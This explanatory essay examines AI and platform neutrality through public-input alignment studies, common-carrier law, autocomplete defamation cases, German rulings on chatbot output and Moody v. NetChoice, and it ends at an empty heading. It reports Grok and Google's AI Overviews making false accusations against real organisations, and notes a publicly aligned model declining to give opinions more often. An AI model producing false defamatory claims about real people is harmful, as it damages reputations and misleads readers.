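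On a test based on opinion polls, the public model was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' views for every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's request for impartiality. A model can therefore express fewer of people's opinions because it follows their wishes about how a chatbot should behave.

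The experiment showed that public votes can change a model's training. It was less successful at settling disputes. Participants mostly agreed, which is easier when the statements are as general as "AI should be respectful". They did not vote on which principle should give way when two conflict, so the model had to resolve those cases. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also objects that the process offers no formal guarantees and does not use established results from social choice theory. With such guarantees, participants would know what the rule can and cannot do to them, although, as the tax example shows, somebody would still have to choose the guarantees.

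### OpenAI's public consultation

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked the public about specific replies instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 requests on contested subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the company's model specification, and compared the rankings.

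People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with the model's reading of the specification, which OpenAI acknowledges may be biased because the company had trained the model on human preferences. The average is also a poor guide to the contested subjects, where a developer most needs a fair rule.

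OpenAI turned some disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, OpenAI did not adopt proposals for more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults, though both had considerable support among participants. OpenAI's general explanation is that people who judge one reply at a time cannot see some wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. That is a fair point about the political proposal, but it also means the consultation was advisory, because the company decided when the public had overlooked something. OpenAI did not check with participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

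In a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants had written or rated for judging the replies. For a request asking whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full dataset includes one criterion that the model should take a clear, one-sided stance and another that it should present arguments for and against. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per request, and here it kept the arguments for and against and dropped the one-sided stance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. Removing conflicting criteria makes the data easier to train on, but it also removes the evidence that people disagreed.

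Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria against a single crowd ranking, which they made by averaging each reply's position across participants. When everyone ranks every reply, this method gives the same ranking as the Borda count. In the tax example, the average positions are 1.8 for a, 1.6 for b and 2.6 for c, so b comes first again. Counting pairwise majorities would have treated participants just as equally and could have produced a different ranking to test against.

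### Stating the rule

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. The voting-theory conditions of anonymity and neutrality exclude some of these rules, including the one that let ten heavy users outvote ninety light ones. They don't settle whether the chatbot should give its opinion of the tax or set out the arguments, and they assume that the voters and options have already been chosen. The developer has to choose whose preferences to collect, which replies people compare and how much weight each vote gets. It can't put these choices to a vote without first deciding who may vote.

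A company could publish these choices beside each default that came from public input. It might report that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four replies written by a model, and that it averaged their rankings and then overruled the result on one point. A reader who speaks only Portuguese, or who would have wanted a fifth reply, would then know which choice to object to.

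## Telegraph, telephone and broadband companies: the duty to serve everyone alike

However a developer combines people's preferences, it still has to decide whose to collect. A common carrier, such as a telephone company, avoids such choices by carrying whatever its customers send without judging it, and hardly anyone blames it for what callers say to each other. The duty to serve everyone alike is much older than computers, and some American policy researchers now want to apply it to companies that sell access to AI models.

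### Where the duty came from

In feudal England, a lord might tell the local ferryman to favour the lord's own produce over a farmer's crop, according to *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), a Brookings article by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Judges responded by requiring ferries and inns to accept all comers. By the nineteenth century, American courts were applying this duty mainly to docks, toll roads, telegraphs and, above all, railways, according to *Common Carriage and Section 230* (Candeub, 2019). Candeub had a stake in the subject as lead counsel in a suit against Twitter over a duty not to discriminate.

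The duty has four main elements:

- The carrier offers its service to the public and must accept anyone who makes a reasonable request.
- Its prices and terms must be reasonable.
- It may not discriminate unreasonably between customers.
- It has only limited responsibility for what its customers' messages say.

The last element, protection from liability, developed late. Carriers of goods had to pay for almost anything they lost or damaged, and the same rule would have ruined a telegraph company that turned an order for 5,000 pork bellies into one for 50,000. Courts therefore let telegraph companies limit their liability for mistakes, as long as senders could pay extra to have a message repeated as a check. Carriers also generally escaped liability for a customer's libels, unless the libel was obvious from the message. Candeub describes the arrangement as a bargain in which the carrier gives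 up the right to choose among senders and messages in return for this protection and privileges such as rights of way.

Lawyers have never settled which businesses the duty covers. When the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to regulate grain warehouses in the 1870s, a dissenting judge asked why the same reasoning would not cover people who sold calico gowns. In the early twentieth century, Bruce Wyman thought monopoly power was the reason for the duty, while Charles Burdick thought it applied to any business that held itself out as open to the public. More recently, Texas tried to extend the duty to social media in a law that reached the Supreme Court.

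### The company that carried the news and the company that wrote it

By 1866 Western Union controlled more than 90% of the American telegraph business, according to *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004). Few Americans sent telegrams, but almost everyone who read a newspaper read reports from the Associated Press (AP), which travelled over Western Union's wires. Lasar (2011) describes a deal in which AP got exclusive access to the network and promised never to support a competing telegraph company. AP refused to supply a San Francisco paper that the economist Henry George was trying to start in 1879, so he moved to Philadelphia to set up a rival news service. Western Union cut him off from the only telegraph line to the West, and the business failed.

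The most serious charge against Western Union concerns the presidential election of 1876. The Democrat Samuel Tilden won the popular vote, but the Republican Rutherford Hayes became president after a dispute over the results in several states. Wu (2010) argues in *The Master Switch* that Western Union secretly gave the Hayes campaign his rivals' telegrams, and that Hayes might not have won without them. In Lasar's version, the telegrams went through AP's general agent. History News Network instead describes the leak of a telegram to the New York Times, which supported Hayes.

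In public, Western Union resisted handing over anyone's telegrams. Jepsen (2014) recounts in *Reversing The Whispering Gallery of Dionysius* that a Democratic-led House committee demanded Republican telegrams about Louisiana, while a Republican-led Senate committee demanded telegrams about an alleged Democratic bribe in Oregon. The company's president, William Orton, objected that Congress was turning telegraph staff into spies on their customers. Western Union released about 3,000 telegrams only after the Speaker of the House threatened its executive committee with prison.

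It is plausible that Western Union secretly leaked telegrams, although Jepsen doesn't mention a leak. The company kept copies of the telegrams it sent, and fighting a subpoena in public wouldn't have stopped it from sharing them privately. It is less likely that a leak decided the election, since a commission of eight Republicans and seven Democrats awarded every disputed vote to Hayes.

AP's bias is easier to establish because its reports appeared in print. Blondheim's *News Over the Wires* finds that AP presented itself as objective while slanting its coverage towards Hayes. Tilden's supporters called AP the "Hayessociated Press".

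Better rules for carriers could have dealt with some of this. A duty to serve all customers would have kept Henry George's news service on the wires. New York had already made it a crime in 1850 for telegraph operators to use or divulge a message without the consent of the sender or recipient. But neither rule would have changed AP's reports about Hayes.

### Two newspapers in Nebraska

Even a duty to carry messages on equal terms requires somebody to decide what counts as equal. An 1860 federal law subsidising a telegraph line to the Pacific required the operator to send messages impartially in the order they arrived, but gave government messages priority.

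The duty was harder to apply to prices. In 1891 the publisher of the Lincoln Daily Call, a Nebraska newspaper, sued Western Union for charging the paper more for AP dispatches than a local rival, the Nebraska State Journal. The Call paid $5 a month for every 100 words it received daily, while the Journal paid $1.50. For 1,500 words a day, the Call paid $75 a month instead of the $22.50 it would have paid at the Journal's rate.

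The Call won at trial, but Nebraska's supreme court reversed the verdict. Western Union served the two papers under different conditions, which justified some difference in price, and the Call had produced no evidence of how much. At a second trial, the judge told the jury to compare the difference in price with the difference in the cost and difficulty of the service. Jurors could consider how busy the wires were by day and by night. If the difference in price was disproportionate, the Call could recover only the excess. The second jury also found for the Call.

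Western Union then argued that no law applied to its prices, because only Congress could regulate business between states and Congress had not done so. In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court called this position startling and upheld the verdict. The court said there was "no cast iron line of uniformity" in what a carrier may charge, but that a difference in price must reflect a difference in service and bear some reasonable relation to the size of that difference.

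The duty therefore permits much unequal treatment. Railways could give large shippers discounts, which infuriated many farmers. Until 1913 AT&T refused to connect its lines with those of many smaller telephone companies, so some businesses kept two telephones. AT&T agreed to carry the smaller companies' calls only to settle an antitrust suit.

Congress made telegraph and telephone companies common carriers by statute in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request and to charge just and reasonable prices. Section 202 of the act forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers in prices, practices or services. It doesn't define "unreasonable", so regulators and courts have to examine each difference, as the Nebraska jury did.

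### Broadband and the meaning of transmission

Tim Wu gave the duty its modern name in a 2003 paper on "network neutrality". He proposed that broadband companies be allowed to protect their networks from harm but not otherwise restrict what people did with their connections. Wu also recognised that treating all data alike does not affect all uses alike. A two-second delay goes unnoticed in an email but ruins a phone call. A network can therefore have neutrality of treatment without neutrality of effect, even though it never looks at what anyone says.

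The first big test concerned Comcast, a cable company that was slowing BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files such as films. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop in 2008, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the FCC had no authority to do so. The FCC adopted broader rules that December. The same court struck down their main provisions in 2014 because the FCC had not classified broadband companies as common carriers and so could not impose a carrier's duties on them.

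In 2015, under Wheeler, the FCC classified broadband companies as common carriers. It reversed that decision in 2017 and restored the classification in April 2024, each time after a change of president. The companies argued throughout that the rules discouraged investment. Brookings replies that their capital spending rose while the 2015 rules were in force and fell after the repeal, but acknowledges that many other decisions affect capital spending.

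On 2 January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules. Its decision depended on two definitions that Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information. Of the two, only the provider of a telecommunications service is a common carrier. The court held that broadband companies offer an information service. Courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of these definitions, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

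The ruling left net neutrality to Congress and the states, without addressing whether it is good policy. California has had its own net neutrality law since 2018, and broadband companies failed to block it in court. Without a new federal law, Americans' protection depends on which state they live in.

Breaches of a rule like this are fairly easy to detect. In a 2019 study that Brookings cites, university researchers found that American wireless companies slowed certain video services around the clock, whether or not their networks were busy. The researchers didn't need to know the companies' motives or judge the videos to find this.

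### A carrier's duty for AI models

Businesses that build products on another company's AI model usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. In *AI Neutrality*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose barring companies that sell this access from discriminating unreasonably between similarly situated customers in price, speed or quality. Their draft law, based on section 202, would also cover a developer's own products, so it could not give its coding tool a faster connection than a competitor's without a good reason.

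Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the start-up's direct access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users left for a competitor. Anthropic said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another company bought Windsurf, which later offered Claude again.

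The draft law would still let developers charge more for better service. They could refuse customers controlled by a foreign adversary or on government sanctions lists, comply with court orders, and act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats. When computing power was scarce, they could not favour companies they had invested in. They also could not charge customers for switching to another model or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with it. They would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

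Ramzanali and Rajan discuss the objection that no developer stays ahead long enough to need such a rule. Their own figures give it some support. According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. They answer that a series of short monopolies can do as much damage as a long one, because small leads compound quickly when technology is changing fast. Windsurf's experience is mixed evidence, because five days' notice was too short to wait for a better model, but it could offer its users other companies' models in the meantime.

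A harder objection is that the draft does not define "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off. But Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its main competitor was not similarly situated to the rest. It could also have said it had too little computing power for everyone. In the Nebraska case, the jury could at least compare prices with the cost of the service. A tribunal would find it harder to decide how much a customer's prospective owner should matter.

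The exceptions also don't cover lawful products that a developer considers harmful, such as an app that encourages lonely people to spend all day talking to it. A developer could probably ban such apps if it banned them for everyone, since the draft forbids only unreasonable discrimination. But a rejected customer could challenge the ban, and a regulator would then have to judge whether the developer's idea of harm was reasonable.

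These difficulties are ordinary in common-carrier law, and courts have long managed them. They are reasons to draft the rule carefully, but they don't make equal access to AI models an incoherent goal.

### Equal access does not make answers neutral

A telephone company can be neutral by giving everyone equal access, because it neither writes its customers' messages nor learns from them. It can connect both sides of an argument without affecting what either side says. A chatbot writes its own replies and may also learn from what users type. In the terms of the 1996 definitions, it generates and transforms information instead of transmitting it unchanged.

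A company that both develops a model and sells access to it therefore combines the roles of Western Union and AP. The Lincoln Daily Call won a fairer price for its AP dispatches but gained no say in what AP wrote. If the dispatches were slanted, both Lincoln papers received the same slant.

Suppose a landlords' association and a tenants' union each build an advice service on the same model. An access rule can guarantee them the same price, speed and version, and the same freedom to change the model's default behaviour with their own instructions. But if the model by default describes rent control as a mistake, both services start from that position, and only the tenants' union has to work to change it.

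A developer might try to extend the carrier's duty from customers to opinions by forbidding its model from discriminating unreasonably between views. It would then have to decide which views are similar enough to require equal treatment. Most people would accept different treatment for the claim that the earth is flat. A carrier can use the cost of sending telegrams at night to judge how much difference in treatment is reasonable, but a developer has no comparable measure for views on rent control or abortion.

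Rules for carriers are more useful on the question of learning from users. Telegraph operators could read every message they handled, and New York passed a law to stop them from using what they read. Ramzanali and Rajan's ban on using customers' confidential information to compete with those customers serves a similar purpose. But it would not stop a developer from training on chats for other reasons, and it protects businesses, most of which are already excluded from training by default. A developer that wanted to learn as little from its users as a telephone company does would have to stop training on consumers' chats too. Its model's values would then come entirely from other data and the developer's own choices.

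A developer should therefore separate its promises about access from its account of the model's values. It could promise that a customer's size, investors or competitors will never change the model's default answer on a contested subject. Outsiders could test this by sending the same questions from different accounts. Even if every account received the same answer, the developer would still have to defend the answer's content.

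## Google's autocomplete: is a company responsible for repeating what its users type?

A company may defend its system's output by saying that the words came from users and it only passed them on. Courts in several countries considered that defence years before chatbots became popular, in cases about autocomplete, the Google search feature that finishes a query while someone is still typing it.

### How a suggestion reaches the search box

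Google introduced autocomplete in April 2009. When someone types "best star trek", the software finds common searches that begin with those words and suggests endings such as "series" or "episodes". The suggestions also depend on language, location, the person's past searches and sudden rises in interest. Someone who types "driving test" in California sees different place names from someone in Ontario. Just after a basketball team's big win, the software may suggest the team's latest game, although more people usually search for the team itself.

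So the suggestions do come from users, but the same set of searches can produce different suggestions depending on which searches the company counts. Suppose a rumour spreads online that a dentist has cheated an insurer. The table gives made-up counts of searches that add "opening hours" or "fraud" to the dentist's name.

| Searches that count | "opening hours" | "fraud" | First suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
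| Whole country, past year | 1,200 | 300 | "opening hours" |
| Whole country, past week | 25 | 180 | "fraud" |
| The dentist's town, past week | 22 | 15 | "opening hours" |
| Whole country, past week, with a minimum of 200 | 25 | 180 | none |

Every row accurately reflects what people typed, but someone still has to choose the period, the region and the minimum count. Google's public explanations give no figures for the period or the minimum. A suggestion can also raise its own count, because a patient who only wanted the opening hours may see "fraud" and select it out of curiosity, which adds another search.

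Google also blocks many suggestions that users' searches would otherwise produce. According to Google's help page, its systems try to catch hateful, violent or sexually explicit predictions, as well as rumours that are unlikely to lead to reliable pages. Staff remove others by hand, along with close variations. Since 2016 Google has had a policy against attaching disparaging terms to named people, so today autocomplete should not suggest "fraud" after the dentist's name, however many users search for it. Another policy forbids predictions that take a position for or against any politician or party. That rule treats all parties alike by hiding some of what users typed.

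Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* notes that Google had always maintained that autocomplete simply reflects what people search for, but that it added policies and manual removals in response to repeated controversies. Google now describes the feature more carefully, saying that predictions reflect real searches but are not simply the most common ones.

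### "Scientology" and "fraud"

In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for civil disputes, decided *Google "Autocomplete"*. The case concerned a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, whom the judgment calls R.S. In May 2010 R.S. discovered that typing his full name into Google produced the suggestions "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had nothing to do with either, and that no search result connected him with them.

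Two courts in Cologne dismissed the claim. The appeal court reasoned that an average user would take the suggestions to mean only that earlier users had typed those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. Since that was true, the court concluded that R.S. had to tolerate the suggestions.

The BGH disagreed about what the suggestions meant. It held that people expect a suggested word to have something to do with the name they have typed. Google encourages this expectation by designing suggestions to be useful, because useful ones attract users and, with them, advertisers. "R.S. fraud" therefore conveyed that there was a factual connection between R.S. and fraud. (Google still maintains on its help page that predictions are not assertions of fact or opinion, but accepts that people may take them that way.)

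The BGH also treated the suggestions as Google's own content. Users had typed the words, but Google's program had analysed their searches, joined the words to the name and offered the result to other people. Google therefore could not rely on the legal protection for services that only transmit or store other people's information.

This did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. The BGH considered the software a legitimate business activity, and noted that defamatory pairings arose only when users behaved in a certain way. Google would be at fault only if it failed to take adequate precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the service impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, although filters might be necessary for some material, such as child pornography. In general, Google had to act once it knew of a violation, and then prevent such violations in future.

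The BGH sent the case back to Cologne. Raab (2014) reports in *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries* that R.S. had asked Google to delete "Scientology" on 4 May 2010. Google replied nine days later that the suggestions arose automatically and that it could not meet individual requests. The Cologne court ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology". The court refused to issue an order about "fraud", which Google had removed quickly, and awarded no damages because it did not consider Google seriously at fault. Both suggestions had come from users through the same software, so the outcomes differed only because of how Google had responded.

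The compromise leaves some of the harm with the victim. R.S. received nothing for the time when anyone who looked him up could see the word "fraud", and people can complain only about suggestions they know of. The company also has to find out whether each complaint is true, which is hard because real fraudsters can complain too. The BGH itself only assumed that R.S.'s denials were true, because no court had yet examined them.

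Courts in other countries reached different results. According to Dispute Resolution Germany's *Federal Supreme Court* (2013), Google had won an autocomplete case in Italy that March and lost one in Japan in April. Five weeks after the German ruling, France's Cour de cassation overturned a judgment against Google for suggesting "escroc" ("crook") after the name of an insurance firm. The court reasoned that the process was automatic and its results unpredictable, so Google had not meant to say anything about the firm.

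The French court looked for intent, while the BGH asked who had put the words together and how readers would understand them. Intent is a sensible test for whether to punish someone for an insult, but it is less useful for deciding whether the suggestion should stay up, since the firm named in it may lose the same customers whether or not Google intended the insult.

### Platforms and neutral rankings

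The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie had already questioned the idea that such companies only host what others say. In "The Politics of 'Platforms'" (2010), Gillespie examined why companies such as YouTube chose the word "platform". The word suggests a flat, open surface from which anyone may speak, which obscures the company's role in choosing what people see. A company can use it to take credit for helping people express themselves while limiting its responsibility for what they express.

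Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) goes further and argues that moderation, meaning the selection and removal of users' material, is central to what platforms offer. Autocomplete supports this, because a list of everything people have typed after a name would be useless, and Google's service consists of picking a few entries from it. But a company can select something without vouching for it. A librarian who puts a book on display is responsible for the display, but usually not for an error inside the book. The BGH's rule fits this distinction fairly well, because it makes Google responsible for its selection without requiring it to verify every entry beforehand.

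If a company must answer for its choices, people may want those choices to be neutral. Campaigners for "search neutrality" have asked for this since about 2009. The law professor James Grimmelmann replied in "Some Skepticism about Search Neutrality" (2010) that nobody could say what an unbiased ranking would be. A search engine exists to put some pages above others, so it cannot treat all websites equally. It also has to guess what each person wants. Somebody who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car, and either order will put the wrong results first for some users. Calling a ranking biased assumes that there is a correct one to compare it with, which Grimmelmann doubted.

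In a later article, "Speech Engines", Grimmelmann compared search engines to advisers, who owe their users loyalty. A search engine can be loyal without being neutral between websites, just as a good doctor doesn't recommend all drugs equally. Grimmelmann did not conclude that search engines should be exempt from the law.

Supporters of search neutrality can reasonably argue that a regulator doesn't need to know the perfect ranking of websites to stop Google from favoring its own services. It only needs to check whether Google applies the same rules to itself as to its competitors. Adam and Shivaun Raff, who founded the price-comparison site Foundem, complained that Google was pushing down sites that competed with its own services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping comparisons at the top of the page while exempting them from the rules that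 demoted rival comparison sites. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

A ban on self-favouring is therefore workable, although some cases will be borderline, such as whether a map shown with an address is a rival product or a better answer. In the United States, the ban may also face a constitutional objection, because the Supreme Court has considered whether ranking is protected speech in a case about Texas's social media law. The ban's main limitation is that it covers only disputes in which the company is a competitor. A regulator could test whether a chatbot recommends its developer's products more often than equally good ones from rivals, but that test would not help decide what the chatbot should say about rent control, where the developer has nothing to sell.

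### The same defence for chatbots

Courts have recently had to decide whether companies can use the autocomplete arguments for systems that write whole answers. In August 2025 Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. One association on the list denied receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, ordered xAI to stop repeating the claim. It held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, even though an AI had written it. Grok also described its answers as based on facts, which gave users more reason to believe them.

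A Munich case dealt with the "other people's data" defence in more detail. In January 2026 two related publishing companies found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, accused them of running subscription scams. The summary had confused them with other businesses. Google argued before LG München I (2026), another regional court, that it was only a search engine, automatically displaying third parties' information in response to users' queries. It also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

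The court rejected both arguments. The summary began with "Yes", grouped the alleged tricks under its own headings and included advice for readers. It also linked the publishers to businesses that none of the cited pages connected with them. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the text, so Google was responsible for it. Readers' ability to check a statement elsewhere does not normally excuse whoever made it, and the court noted that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them.

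LG München I distinguished the case from autocomplete because a suggested search is closer to a question, whereas the summary gave an answer. In this case, though, Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" after the publisher's name, and the summary then confirmed the accusation. The policy on named people would not have prevented this, since it protects individuals and the publisher was a company.

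The court's best argument is that if Google were not responsible, nobody would be. The publishers could not demand a correction from the websites, because the websites had never made the claim. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) recounts a similar point that the law professor Eugene Volokh made about American law in 2023. The same argument applies to a chatbot that learns from its users. If it combines fragments of a thousand conversations into a false statement about a stranger, probably none of the thousand users said it, and none of them chose to tell it to the person reading it.

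Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled on the same product. A perfume company had sued because Google's AI features listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that Google did not steer the content of these texts and only created the technical conditions for presenting third parties' content. This was a trademark case, so the company had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The imitations also appeared on the linked websites, whereas the Munich summary had invented a connection. Still, the courts described Google's control differently. Google designs the system that writes the summaries but doesn't choose each sentence, and either fact can seem decisive, depending on the legal test.

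Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems generate, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich. The Berlin ruling makes this look less settled. Google said it would appeal against the Munich decision (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026), and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) is due to consider the question in the Hamm case.

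Under Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Chris Cox, who co-wrote it, has said that it will not protect ChatGPT, because ChatGPT creates content. Brown thinks the answer should depend on the circumstances, including what the user did. The law professor Jess Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got round them. This is the most convincing version of the "users did it" defence. It applies when someone tricks a chatbot into writing a libel, but it does not let the company blame earlier users whose ordinary conversations it chose to train on.

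In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation suit over false accusations by Google's Bard chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation law and postponed the new questions about AI. One of these is whether Google deliberately built in a bias against Starbuck, as he alleges, citing the chatbot as his source.

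### Correcting a default after a complaint

Users are not responsible for what a company's system tells other people just because the system learned from them. The BGH's approach shows that a company can take responsibility without first proving that its system is neutral. It can let people report false or unfair answers, investigate each report within a fixed time, and make sure the fault does not return when it retrains the model on new conversations.

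The Munich publishers emailed Google on 2 February 2026 and learned that it did not handle complaints at that address, so they resubmitted the complaint through an online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. False claims are harder to correct in a chatbot than in autocomplete, where deleting a suggestion and its close variations largely solves the problem. A language model writes a new answer each time, so the developer has to ask the question in many ways to find out whether the false claim is gone.

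Complaints work best when a mistake has harmed a particular person and somebody can check it. A model that describes rent control as a mistake by default may influence millions of people without giving any one of them much reason to complain. A tenant who reads that answer in a private chat may not know that everyone else gets it too. Those who complain are likely to be the people with the most time or the best lawyers, so correcting only what they report could introduce a new slant. For defaults like this, the company has to publish its reasons before anyone complains.

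## Texas's social media law in the Supreme Court: does a feed that follows its users express a view?

Like autocomplete, which repeats what people type, a social media feed can follow its users, showing each person more of what they click, watch or share. A company that runs its feed this way can say that users decide what appears and that the company has no view of its own. American judges came close to ruling on that claim after Texas tried to stop large platforms from favouring some opinions over others.

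### The Texas and Florida laws

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws against what their governments saw as the silencing of conservatives online. Under the Texas law, HB 20, social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States may not "censor" a post because of its viewpoint, with some exceptions. Censoring includes deleting a post, demoting it, or cutting off its advertising income. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and deal with any appeal within 14 days.

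HB 20 requires platforms to treat opinions neutrally, which has some strange results. Texas's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda, but could not remove lawful posts in favour of it and keep the posts against it.

The Texas legislature justified the law partly by declaring that the largest platforms are common carriers, like telephone companies, because they dominate the market.

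Florida's law does more to protect particular speakers. Platforms may not demote posts by or about political candidates, or act against a news organisation because of what it publishes. They must also apply their own standards consistently and give users a "thorough rationale" for each removal within seven days. Texas's law uses "censor" to describe what platforms do to posts, while *Speech Nirvanas* (Goldman, 2024) calls both states' statutes censorship laws.

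### What the Supreme Court decided

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued both states under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. District judges blocked both laws, but the appeals courts disagreed with each other. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that a platform that removes or demotes a post is acting on its own view of what is worth spreading. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that such decisions are not speech, and that even if they were, Texas could regulate them to protect a diversity of ideas.

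In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine justices agreed to set aside both rulings and send the cases back. The associations had challenged the laws as a whole, so they had to show that each law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out whether the laws applied to private messages, Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy, or whether applying them there would restrict anyone's speech.

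Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless explained where she thought the Fifth Circuit had gone wrong. Under the Court's earlier decisions, forcing someone to carry other people's messages raises a First Amendment problem only if it would alter that person's own expression. Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticised, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade include a gay and lesbian group. But California could make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, because the owner did not claim to be expressing anything. Congress could make law schools admit military recruiters, because the schools were not speaking when they hosted job interviews.

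Kagan concluded that the two main feeds were more like the newspaper and the parade. Facebook and YouTube have written standards on topics such as hate speech and false claims about vaccines, and they write algorithms to enforce them. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. The platforms accept most posts, but the parade's organisers had also let in almost everyone. Kagan reasoned that choosing what to exclude and how to arrange the rest is expressive, even when other people wrote every item.

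Texas's purpose also counted against it, because the state wanted to correct the mix of opinions in the feeds, and Kagan wrote that governments may not "un-bias" private expression. The Court uses "viewpoint discrimination" for something governments must not do, but Texas used the term to stop private companies from deciding which views to convey. Kagan noted that governments can still widen access to information in other ways, such as enforcing competition law.

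None of this means that the feeds are neutral. The First Amendment protects an editor's choices whether or not they are fair, so a platform could win the case while admitting that it favours one side.

The discussion of the feeds also leaves the question partly open. Five justices joined that part of the opinion, and lower courts will probably follow its reasoning, but the Court did not strike down either law. Justice Clarence Thomas called the discussion unnecessary to the decision and urged the lower courts to keep considering whether platforms are common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, objected that the companies had not disclosed how their algorithms worked.

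### Feeds that respond only to behaviour

The majority's reasoning depends on the platforms having their own content standards. In footnote 5, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving them what they seem to want without applying independent standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, discussed such feeds in a separate opinion. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the software does most of the deleting. Barrett thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that just shows each user what it predicts they will like. She also imagined a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model decide what is hateful. In that case, it is unclear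 whether any human has chosen to exclude a particular view. Barrett left both questions open.

Commentators disagree about how much these passages leave unprotected. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) reads the majority as protecting only curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines. An interviewee on First Amendment Watch thinks that programming an algorithm to choose content is almost always an editorial decision. The JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, describes the footnote as an exception for non-expressive algorithms. The EFF, a digital rights group, says only that the Court did not assess choices made solely from users' behaviour. The EFF's reading is closest to the text, because the Court declined to deal with the question.

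Even when a feed has no content standards and only follows its users, the company has to choose which of their actions count. Suppose the feed can show one of two posts about a planned bypass. Of every 100 readers, 12 would click "like" on an engineer's summary and 2 would reply to it, while 5 would click "like" on an angry post and 10 would reply. If the feed counts only likes, the summary wins by 12 to 5. If it counts likes and replies equally, the angry post wins by 15 to 14.

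That decision can favour one side of the argument about the bypass without expressing an opinion on it. The law schools also chose which recruiters to admit, and the Court did not consider those choices a message. A feed that follows only behaviour could therefore have effects that aren't neutral and still not count as the company's speech, so whether the First Amendment protects a system is a separate question from whether the system is neutral.

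### What has happened since

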